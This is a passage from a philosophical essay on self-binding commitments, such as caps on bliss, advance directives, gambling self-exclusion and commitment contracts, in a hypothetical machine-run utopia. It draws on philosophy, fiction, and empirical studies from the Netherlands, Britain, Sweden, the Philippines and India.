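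Paul Schofield uses the same example to argue that people owe something to their future selves. In his view, the young Russian wrongs his older self by restricting his choices, and he can't waive the older man's complaint for him. Muñoz replies that this would forbid too much. Someone who has a crooked wisdom tooth taken out imposes an unpleasant hour on a later self who can't yet agree to it, and there is nothing wrong with that. So restricting one's later self can be acceptable when it makes one's life as a whole better, though the young Russian may have misjudged what was better.

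Nadia has hardly changed between Monday and Tuesday, so the Russian's case has little bearing on her. It matters much more for someone who caps her bliss at age twenty and asks the machine to lift the cap at age two hundred. By then she may share few memories and no projects with the young woman who set it. A lock should therefore weaken over time, either because the old commitment has lost much of its force, as Parfit's view implies, or because the young woman had little right to decide for her in the first place, as Beck's objection implies.

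Dowie (2024), in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*, argues that a commitment can survive even a complete break between selves. She is writing about advance decisions, in which people refuse particular medical treatments in case they later lose the ability to decide. She accepts Parfit's account of identity but argues that these decisions bind doctors much as a contract would, and a contract such as a life insurance policy can take effect after the person who bought it has died. The patient's body and legal identity also persist, which is enough to connect the person who signed the decision with the later patient.

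The hardest case for this view is Margo, an example Dowie takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Margo refused life-saving treatment in advance and then developed Alzheimer's disease. She now seems to enjoy her days, although she doesn't remember them. Dworkin would still honour her decision out of respect for the person who made it. Dowie agrees, and suggests that the matter is clearer if we imagine Margo constantly screaming. But that change only makes a hard case easy, and the contented Margo is the one who resembles Ruth, the woman whose values would change in bliss. Dowie also argues that a contented Margo may well suffer later as the disease progresses, which is a good point about dementia but needn't be true of bliss.

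The comparison with contracts doesn't help much in Nadia's case either. The parties to a contract can usually agree to cancel it, and patients can normally withdraw an advance decision while they are still able to decide. Margo's advance decision binds her because she has lost that ability. So Dowie's argument might apply to someone too absorbed in bliss to think, but not to someone who is thinking clearly and has changed her mind. Dowie herself recommends that people review their advance decisions periodically, because people change so much over time.

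### Locks that never open

A person who hands over the right of release for good does something close to selling herself into slavery. Mill objected to that sale because it uses freedom to give freedom up, and he thought the point applied well beyond slavery. He doubted that any agreement, except one about money, should leave people with no liberty at all to withdraw. He also cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's opinion that the law should enforce promises of personal service only for a limited time.

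Feinberg disagrees in *Harm to Self*. He thinks Mill confuses a person's freedom with her right to decide what to do with it. A sovereign country can give up its independence by joining another, and in doing so it exercises its sovereignty. A person who is sovereign over her own life can likewise give up her freedom, provided the choice is fully voluntary. Feinberg still wouldn't want the law to enforce slavery contracts, largely because it is so hard to establish that the signer chose voluntarily, and a mistake would be terrible.

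That practical worry would be much smaller in a machine-run utopia. With a person's permission, the machine could examine her mind to find out whether anyone had pressured or misled her. A follower of Feinberg might then have to let a calm, well-informed person bind herself permanently either to refuse bliss or to remain in it.

Mill's argument applies differently to these two locks. Permanent, absorbing bliss takes away all her later choices, as slavery does. A permanent cap on bliss takes away one option and may protect the rest, just as the ropes kept Ulysses from one island and got him home. Gerald Dworkin's principle, which allows paternalism that preserves a wider range of freedom, would support the cap. But the woman might one day be in a misery that only bliss could relieve, and be unable to correct her mistake. A permanent lock is hard to justify when a long one that she could renew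 would work nearly as well.

### Guardians who may use force

In Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, where adults can delete their own judgement, people who don't trust themselves can use a Werewolf Contract to appoint someone who may use force to keep them away from addictions, bad dreams and other changes they might make to their own minds. The name presumably refers to a werewolf who would want to be chained up before the full moon.

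When Yudkowsky complained that one weak moment could ruin a person in this society, a reader pointed out that this wasn't true of anyone who had signed such a contract. Another reader thought people could cancel the contract first, which is Hobbes's point again. The contract protects them only if the guardian can refuse to release them, and a guardian with that power can also refuse someone who has a good reason to be released.

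Unlike a fixed rule, a guardian can wait to see what happens before deciding. The disadvantage is that the guardian may forbid things the person would have allowed.

A third reader noticed that someone could also be in a weak moment when they approve a lock against all later ones. People already make permanent changes to their bodies this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Matej Cíbik's example of Amy, who at eighteen has her favourite singer's name and picture tattooed on her face, neck and hands. Someone frightened by one terrible experience might likewise have the machine block every future change to her mind, including one that would have cured her depression. In Wright's novel, Orpheus, the richest man in history, has altered his brain so that his values can never change, and he is badly out of touch with the society around him.

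### A man who makes himself more cautious

In Stuart Armstrong's story "The Adventure", a man named Grant locks himself into a safety setting without any obvious moment of weakness. He has died and woken up in a machine-run society, where his granddaughter, now far more intelligent than he is, tries to teach him how to live. He finds this patronising and demands full control of his mind. She warns him that this is extremely dangerous, then gives him a laptop that can adjust his emotions. Grant sensibly begins by making himself more cautious, to avoid rash and permanent changes. Now more cautious, he thinks the increase was too small and adds a little more.

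When Grant's granddaughter next visits, she faces lasers, explosives and a falling city. He has built a fortress hundreds of kilometres across and is shivering inside a giant suit of armour. Each adjustment seemed sensible to the version of Grant who made it. If every version thought it wise to be 10% more cautious, fifty adjustments would make him about 117 times as cautious as he was at the start. The original Grant would surely have rejected the last adjustment, though he might have approved the first.

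His granddaughter removes the fortress and restores his old personality. He is furious that she has overwritten his mind without asking. She answers that most moral systems would approve, that the contract he signed to have his body frozen allows it, and that simulations of his past self agreed. She also says he will give his permission afterwards. He thinks about it and admits she did the right thing.

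Grant's approval is better evidence than Sledge's, because the surgeons who operated on Sledge, the inventor in Williamson's story, could have made him approve of anything. Grant's granddaughter restored his earlier temperament and let him keep his memory of the fortress, so he could compare the two. But she had also predicted that he would approve. Grant works out that she would never have let him go mad, or at least not in that way, if he had been the sort of man who wouldn't admit it.

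Grant later learns to change himself gradually, starting with temporary, supervised changes. He has his capacity for angst removed, for example, but arranges to receive a message whenever angst would once have made him act. At the end, he discovers that a mind grown from his own, created when he woke up, has sometimes secretly acted as his guardian, and he joins with it. So he never had the unguarded freedom he demanded. Armstrong presents this as a happy ending, and Grant is content with it. Pettit would presumably be less content, because Grant could ruin himself only as long as his guardians let him.

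Having the original Grant judge every proposed change would have stopped him after an adjustment or two. But if the original had the final say forever, Grant could never outgrow him and would end up like Orpheus. It would be better to consult a version of him from, say, a year earlier, who could stop him from transforming himself in an afternoon but still let him change slowly.

### Terms between release and refusal

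The machine has at least four options between opening a lock on request and never opening it.

| Term | What the machine does if Nadia asks for release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Refuses until the date arrives | She may need release sooner, or be tempted on the date itself |
| Delayed release | Agrees, but makes her wait | Too slow if she is in pain or danger |
| Release only when sober | Agrees if she is thinking clearly | She can think clearly and still be tempted |
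| Guardian with discretion | Asks the person she appointed | The guardian may be wrong, or may have changed |

Delay works very well against present bias. Suppose Nadia can have bliss whenever she likes as long as she orders it a day ahead. On Tuesday she can order only Wednesday's bliss, so the pleasure and the downside are both in the future. The total is 0.5 × (10 − 15) = −2.5, so she won't order it. But if she has come to value a day of bliss at 20, the total is 0.5 × (20 − 15) = +2.5, and she will. The machine doesn't have to decide whether her earlier or present self is right, because the delay stops her from acting on a passing temptation but still lets her act on a lasting change of mind.

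The delay works only if Nadia has to order the bliss itself, not just the option of having it. If she could unlock Wednesday in advance, telling herself that she probably wouldn't use it, she would wake up on Wednesday with bliss available at once and a total of +2.5. The delay also has to outlast the temptation, so a one-day delay would be useless against a craving that lasted a week.

Putting an expiry date on the lock fits Parfit's idea that commitments weaken as people change, and Humboldt's preference for limited terms. The weak point is the day the lock expires, when bliss is suddenly available and renewing means giving it up now. Nadia should therefore decide a month beforehand whether to renew, for the same reason that she should order bliss a day ahead.

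Releasing people only when they are sober is a natural way to apply Kanygina's view that careless release doesn't count. It would deal with someone who was drunk, and with Ruth if the machine brought her out of bliss before asking. But it wouldn't have stopped the German patient, who was calm when he asked for a higher voltage. It could also be abused, because a machine that treated the wish for release as proof of a disordered mind, much as Williamson's humanoids treated objections, would never release anyone. The test must not depend on what the person is asking for. Anyone who has to be clear-headed to undo a lock should have to be equally clear-headed to make one, which would prevent people from locking themselves in during a panic.

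A guardian can respond to events the other terms don't allow for, such as a death in the family that makes Nadia's old plan pointless. But Beck's remarks about the Russian's wife apply to guardians too. Over a few decades, Nadia's sister may come to dislike her, or go into permanent bliss herself. Nadia could limit the danger by letting her sister end a lock early but not extend it.

These terms can be combined. For the next year, Nadia might have to order bliss a day in advance. She could renew the rule a month before it ends, and her sister could cancel it at any time. This would protect her from most sudden urges without letting one earlier decision bind her for life.

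None of this suits locks against pain relief. Waiting a day for bliss does Nadia very little harm. But if a pregnant woman has told the machine to refuse her pain relief and changes her mind during labour, a day's delay may mean she gets it only after the birth. She should get it as soon as she asks. The lock will then be too weak to hold her to her plan, though it will still make her ask before she gets relief.

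The climber who falls into a crevasse in one of Bostrom's zones can't wait either. If they agreed beforehand that the machine wouldn't rescue them, Feinberg's argument supports leaving them there, provided they really meant it. But the case for holding people to their word has so far depended on their being alive afterwards. The drunk man's friends can explain themselves to him in the morning, and Nadia can complain on Wednesday and choose different terms. The climber will be dead, so the machine should insist that everyone who enters has a safe word. Knowing they could always use it would take away some of the danger climbers came for, but they could still take back a mistake.

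## How does self-binding work out when people try it today?

People already make arrangements like Nadia's. Dutch psychiatric patients can authorise doctors to treat them later against their will, and gamblers can have betting companies turn them away. In field experiments, smokers and drinkers have staked money on their own behaviour. These arrangements differ a good deal in who enforces them and how a person can get out.

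### Agreeing in advance to compulsory treatment

Someone with bipolar disorder may be well for years and then have a crisis in which they refuse treatment they would normally want. In a self-binding directive, they consent to that treatment beforehand and ask doctors to ignore the later refusal. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023), the Netherlands is one of very few countries with a law on such directives, which it has had since 2008.

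*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three countries, sets out the Dutch rules. A person aged sixteen or over writes the directive with the professional who treats them. An independent doctor must confirm that the person has mental capacity, roughly the ability to understand and weigh the decision. The directive must describe the circumstances that call for treatment, the treatment itself, how long it may last and when it must stop.

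A judge, not the person's own doctor, decides whether those circumstances have arrived. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, explain that a public prosecutor petitions the judge, who relies partly on a statement from an independent psychiatrist. For ordinary compulsory care, the judge must find a mental disorder, a resulting risk of harm, and no milder way to reduce that risk. A directive can allow compulsory care sooner. One patient told van Melle and colleagues that without a directive nobody could have admitted them, because their episodes never became dangerous enough.

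The rule for withdrawing a directive resembles the rule of releasing Nadia only when she is sober. The health lawyer Slabbers writes in *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* that people can change or withdraw a directive at any time if they have capacity then. This rule conflicts with the early trigger. If doctors step in at the first signs of mania, the patient may still have capacity and could revoke the directive just when it was about to help. If doctors wait until capacity has clearly gone, much of the harm may already have happened. The Staatsblad (2006), the official gazette, shows that the original law also made each directive lapse after a year unless the patient renewed it.

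Under Dutch law, advance consent to psychiatric treatment is more binding than advance refusal. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, psychiatric patients can also refuse treatment in advance, but doctors may override the refusal if the patient meets the criteria for compulsory care.

Hardly anyone uses self-binding directives. The Ministerie van VWS's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (2024), an official Dutch count, found that judges authorised compulsory care 15,655 times in 2023, and that only about three authorisations a month, or roughly one in 430, rested on one.

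Slow procedures are part of the reason. Authorisation can take more than four weeks, while a crisis can develop in days. A nurse told van Melle and colleagues about a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment should begin, but the authorisation still missed its three-day target. Another patient's directive asked for medication immediately on admission, but it took a week to reach the ward. A third patient's sister warned the clinic that a crisis was starting. The staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing, but within a few weeks the sister proved right. Van Melle and colleagues propose that a judge decide within 24 hours, at the joint request of the psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts. A draft amendment on the Dutch government's consultation site, Internetconsultatie.nl, also aims to make the directives more effective.

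The 21 interviewees mostly approved of the directives anyway. A policy expert said some patients found having a directive so reassuring that they continued treatment voluntarily. But the interviewers chose people with experience of directives, and only seven were patients, so we can't tell from the interviews how patients usually fare.

Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) tested a looser arrangement than self-binding in a French trial. Trained people who had been mentally ill themselves helped patients write ordinary advance directives, which doctors were free to disregard. Over the following year, 27% of these patients had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of patients who received the usual care. The trial can't separate the effect of the document from that of the helper, but it suggests that planning ahead can do some good even when the plan isn't binding.

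### What patients think of being bound

Many more people like the idea of self-binding than use it. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for an advance plan to hold even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% said yes, 13% were undecided and 10% said no.

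Those figures probably overstate the support. Only about 6% of the people on the list completed the survey, and the question began by telling them that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Agreeing also did not commit them to anything. The reasons they gave are more informative. Among the 463 supporters who explained their answer clearly, 89% said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell, and 36% had been through compulsory detention, compared with 25% of the opponents who gave reasons.

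Of those 65 opponents, 26 said their thinking during an episode was valid. The survey can't show whether they were right, or whether their episodes differed from other people's. Either way, it would be a mistake to write a self-binding directive for everyone with the diagnosis.

People who argue for holding someone to an earlier choice often assume that the person will be grateful afterwards. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009) interviewed patients in England a year after hospitals had admitted them against their will, and 40% thought the admission had been justified. These patients had not asked in advance to be admitted, and people who had might well be more grateful. But a machine shouldn't assume that someone it overrules will be grateful later.

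### Gamblers who ban themselves

Self-exclusion from gambling has far more users, probably because it is easy to arrange. Britain's GAMSTOP is a free online register, and every online gambling company with a British licence has to turn away the people on it. Users choose a term of six months, one year or five years when they sign up, and they cannot cancel early. After the term ends, the ban continues until they ask GAMSTOP to lift it and wait another 24 hours. GAMSTOP therefore combines a minimum term with the kind of delay that would suit Nadia.

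Sweden has had a similar national register, Spelpaus, since 2019. It covers casinos and betting shops as well as websites. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, surveyed 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year and found that 9% had excluded themselves. Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020), in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, surveyed 997 online gamblers and found that 7% had. These figures are high for a measure that is mainly useful to people with a gambling problem, since most gamblers don't have one.

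Many people on Sweden's self-exclusion register gamble anyway, typically on foreign websites that have no Swedish licence and don't check the register. Evasion was common before online gambling too. Robert Ladouceur and colleagues (2000) questioned 220 people who were excluding themselves from a casino in Quebec. About a quarter had done so before. Of these repeat users, 30% had given up gambling completely during the earlier ban, but 36% had gone back to the casino and half had gambled in other ways. Their return to the scheme shows that the first ban hadn't solved the problem, but it also suggests that they didn't much regret having tried it.

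A ban can still help even if people sometimes evade it. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* followed people excluded from Swiss casinos and compared them with other gamblers. The excluded group gambled less often, for less time and with less money, and the improvement still held twelve months later. Some of it might have happened without the ban, because people tend to exclude themselves when their gambling is at its worst. Swiss casinos can also ban customers who haven't asked to be banned, so the results may not be due to self-binding alone.

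### Smokers who staked their own money

A commitment contract makes giving in expensive but still possible. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested one with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered some of them, chosen at random, a savings account. For six months, the smokers could deposit money but not withdraw it. Anyone who then passed a urine test for nicotine got the money back without interest, and anyone who failed or didn't turn up lost it all to charity.

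Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. By the end they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income. Twenty-nine passed the test and 54 failed.

The contract looks better when Giné and colleagues compare everyone who was offered it, including those who declined, with smokers who weren't. They gave both groups a surprise test after a year, when no deposits were at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass, depending on how the researchers counted people they couldn't test. Only 9 to 15% of the other smokers passed, so the relative improvement is large, but its statistical significance is borderline. Almost everyone in a third group accepted pictures of diseased lungs and other effects of smoking to carry around, but the pictures had no clear effect.

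The smokers could weaken their commitment by smoking and losing the deposit, or by no longer adding to it. Most of those who failed did both. Their average deposit was only 277 pesos, compared with 1,080 for those who passed, and by the middle of the contract only about one in ten was still paying in. Their smaller deposits meant that they lost less money but also had less reason to quit.

Of the 29 people who passed at six months, 15 failed the surprise test at twelve. One woman, who worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, said fear of losing her savings had helped her resist. She started smoking again after about a year, was soon smoking 20 a day, and wasn't sure she would sign another contract. Two others who had quit for good thought they would have managed it eventually anyway.

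An American trial helps to explain the low take-up. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) offered some smokers a reward of about 800 dollars for quitting. They asked others to deposit 150 dollars of their own, which they would get back with another 650 if they quit. About 90% of those offered the reward accepted it, compared with only 14% of those offered the deposit, so the reward produced more quitters overall. But Halpern and colleagues estimated that the deposit worked considerably better among people willing to accept either. The risk of losing their own money seems to give people a strong incentive to quit, but also to deter most of them from signing up.

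### Drinkers who gave up pay

The strongest evidence that people want to restrict their own future choices comes from *Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019), a study of 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. The men earned about 300 rupees (5 dollars) a day, and only those who drank at least three standard drinks a day could take part. For three weeks they came to an office each evening and took a breathalyser test.

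Schilbach paid some of the men 120 rupees if they arrived sober and 60 if they didn't. After a few days, one group could choose to keep these terms for the next six visits or take a flat payment whether or not they drank.

| Flat payment on offer | Cost of choosing sobriety pay, if sober | Cost if not sober | Share choosing sobriety pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 rupees | None (gains 30) | 30 | About two thirds |
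| 120 rupees | None | 60 | About half |
| 150 rupees | 30 | 90 | About a third |

The first row is weak evidence of self-binding, because a man who expected to be sober most evenings would earn more by choosing sobriety pay. In the last row, sobriety pay leaves a man with less money than the alternative even if he always stays sober. A third of the men still chose it, giving up at least a tenth of a day's income and gaining only a reason to stay sober.

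The men in Schilbach's study may have chosen sobriety pay to please the researchers, but they didn't seem to regret it. Demand for it rose slightly from one week to the next. On the last day, Schilbach offered everyone the same choice, and men who had been on sobriety pay throughout were about 14 percentage points more likely to give up money for it than men who had never had it. Men who were more sober when they chose were also more likely to want it, which supports asking people about self-binding when temptation is low.

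Sobriety pay raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points. It hardly changed how much they drank, because most of those who responded just started later in the day. Men offered sobriety pay still saved over 50% more than men who received similar payments without conditions, although they didn't earn noticeably more. Schilbach also locked some men's savings until the end of the study. This helped men who were not on sobriety pay but added nothing for those who were, apparently because men who were sober in the evening no longer needed a lock on their money.

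The men could easily get out of their commitments. They could choose again after six visits, and for ethical reasons Schilbach let any man leave the study on any day and take his savings with him.

### Wanting a lock and keeping to it

Schilbach compares his results with those of about 25 other experiments. When a commitment carried no fee, the share of people who accepted it ranged from 11% of the Filipino smokers to 91% of a group of Kenyan dairy farmers, who wanted the buyer to hold back their milk money and pay it in larger sums. In many of the studies, the share was between a quarter and two thirds. Even a tiny fee can put people off. In one American experiment, 59% of students accepted a free commitment to a work schedule, but only 9% would pay 25 cents for it. The drivers in Chennai are unusual, perhaps because most had been drinking for years and knew what to expect of themselves.

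If a machine offered everyone locks against temptation, many people would probably refuse them, including some who would benefit. Some of those people may not realise how tempted they will be, while others may realise it and still prefer to stay free, and take-up figures can't show how many people are in each group.

Whether people stick to a lock depends largely on what somebody checks. The drivers stayed sober for the breathalyser and drank afterwards. Swedish gamblers moved to sites that don't check the register, and half the Filipino smokers who passed the announced test failed the surprise one. The person checking may matter as well as the penalty. When the Filipino bank sent someone each week to collect deposits, 12% of smokers signed up, against 4% of those who had to go to a branch. The collectors saved people a trip, but they would also have noticed if a client smelled of smoke.

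The evidence on regret is the weakest, because few of these studies asked about it directly. Researchers mostly have to infer it from whether people sign up again, and people who regret binding themselves may be hard to reach for a follow-up interview.

### Why a machine's locks would be different

A machine could remove many of the faults in today's self-binding arrangements. It would never lose a directive for a week or wait a month for a court, and no foreign website could help people get around it. This would be a great improvement for someone with bipolar disorder. The machine could also detect an episode as early as the patient's sister did and act on the terms the patient had set.

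But some of those faults also protect people. A smoker who decides that the contract was a mistake can light a cigarette and lose 11 dollars, a gambler who signed up in a panic can buy a lottery ticket abroad, and a Dutch patient can dispute the trigger before a judge. People use such exits when a lock no longer suits them as well as when they are tempted, so the exits correct some mistakes. If a machine enforced Nadia's lock perfectly, she would have to foresee every good reason for leaving before she signed. Any driver who hated his lock could have left the same evening, so it is risky to infer from the drivers' satisfaction that people would be content with a lock they couldn't escape.

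The low take-up may not carry over either. People might want fewer locks from a machine because they would know it would enforce them, or more because bliss would frighten them more than cigarettes do. Today's locks are also short by utopian standards. GAMSTOP's longest minimum term is five years and the Chennai choice covered six visits, so we can't learn from either what it is like to live for a century under a rule one made at twenty.

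All these people were also binding themselves to avoid a harmful habit or to accept treatment, not to stay in a state of pleasure. The evidence therefore lends some support to a cap on bliss but none to permanent bliss. Researchers are unlikely to find out how people would fare under a commitment they could never undo, because ethics committees don't allow studies that stop volunteers from leaving.
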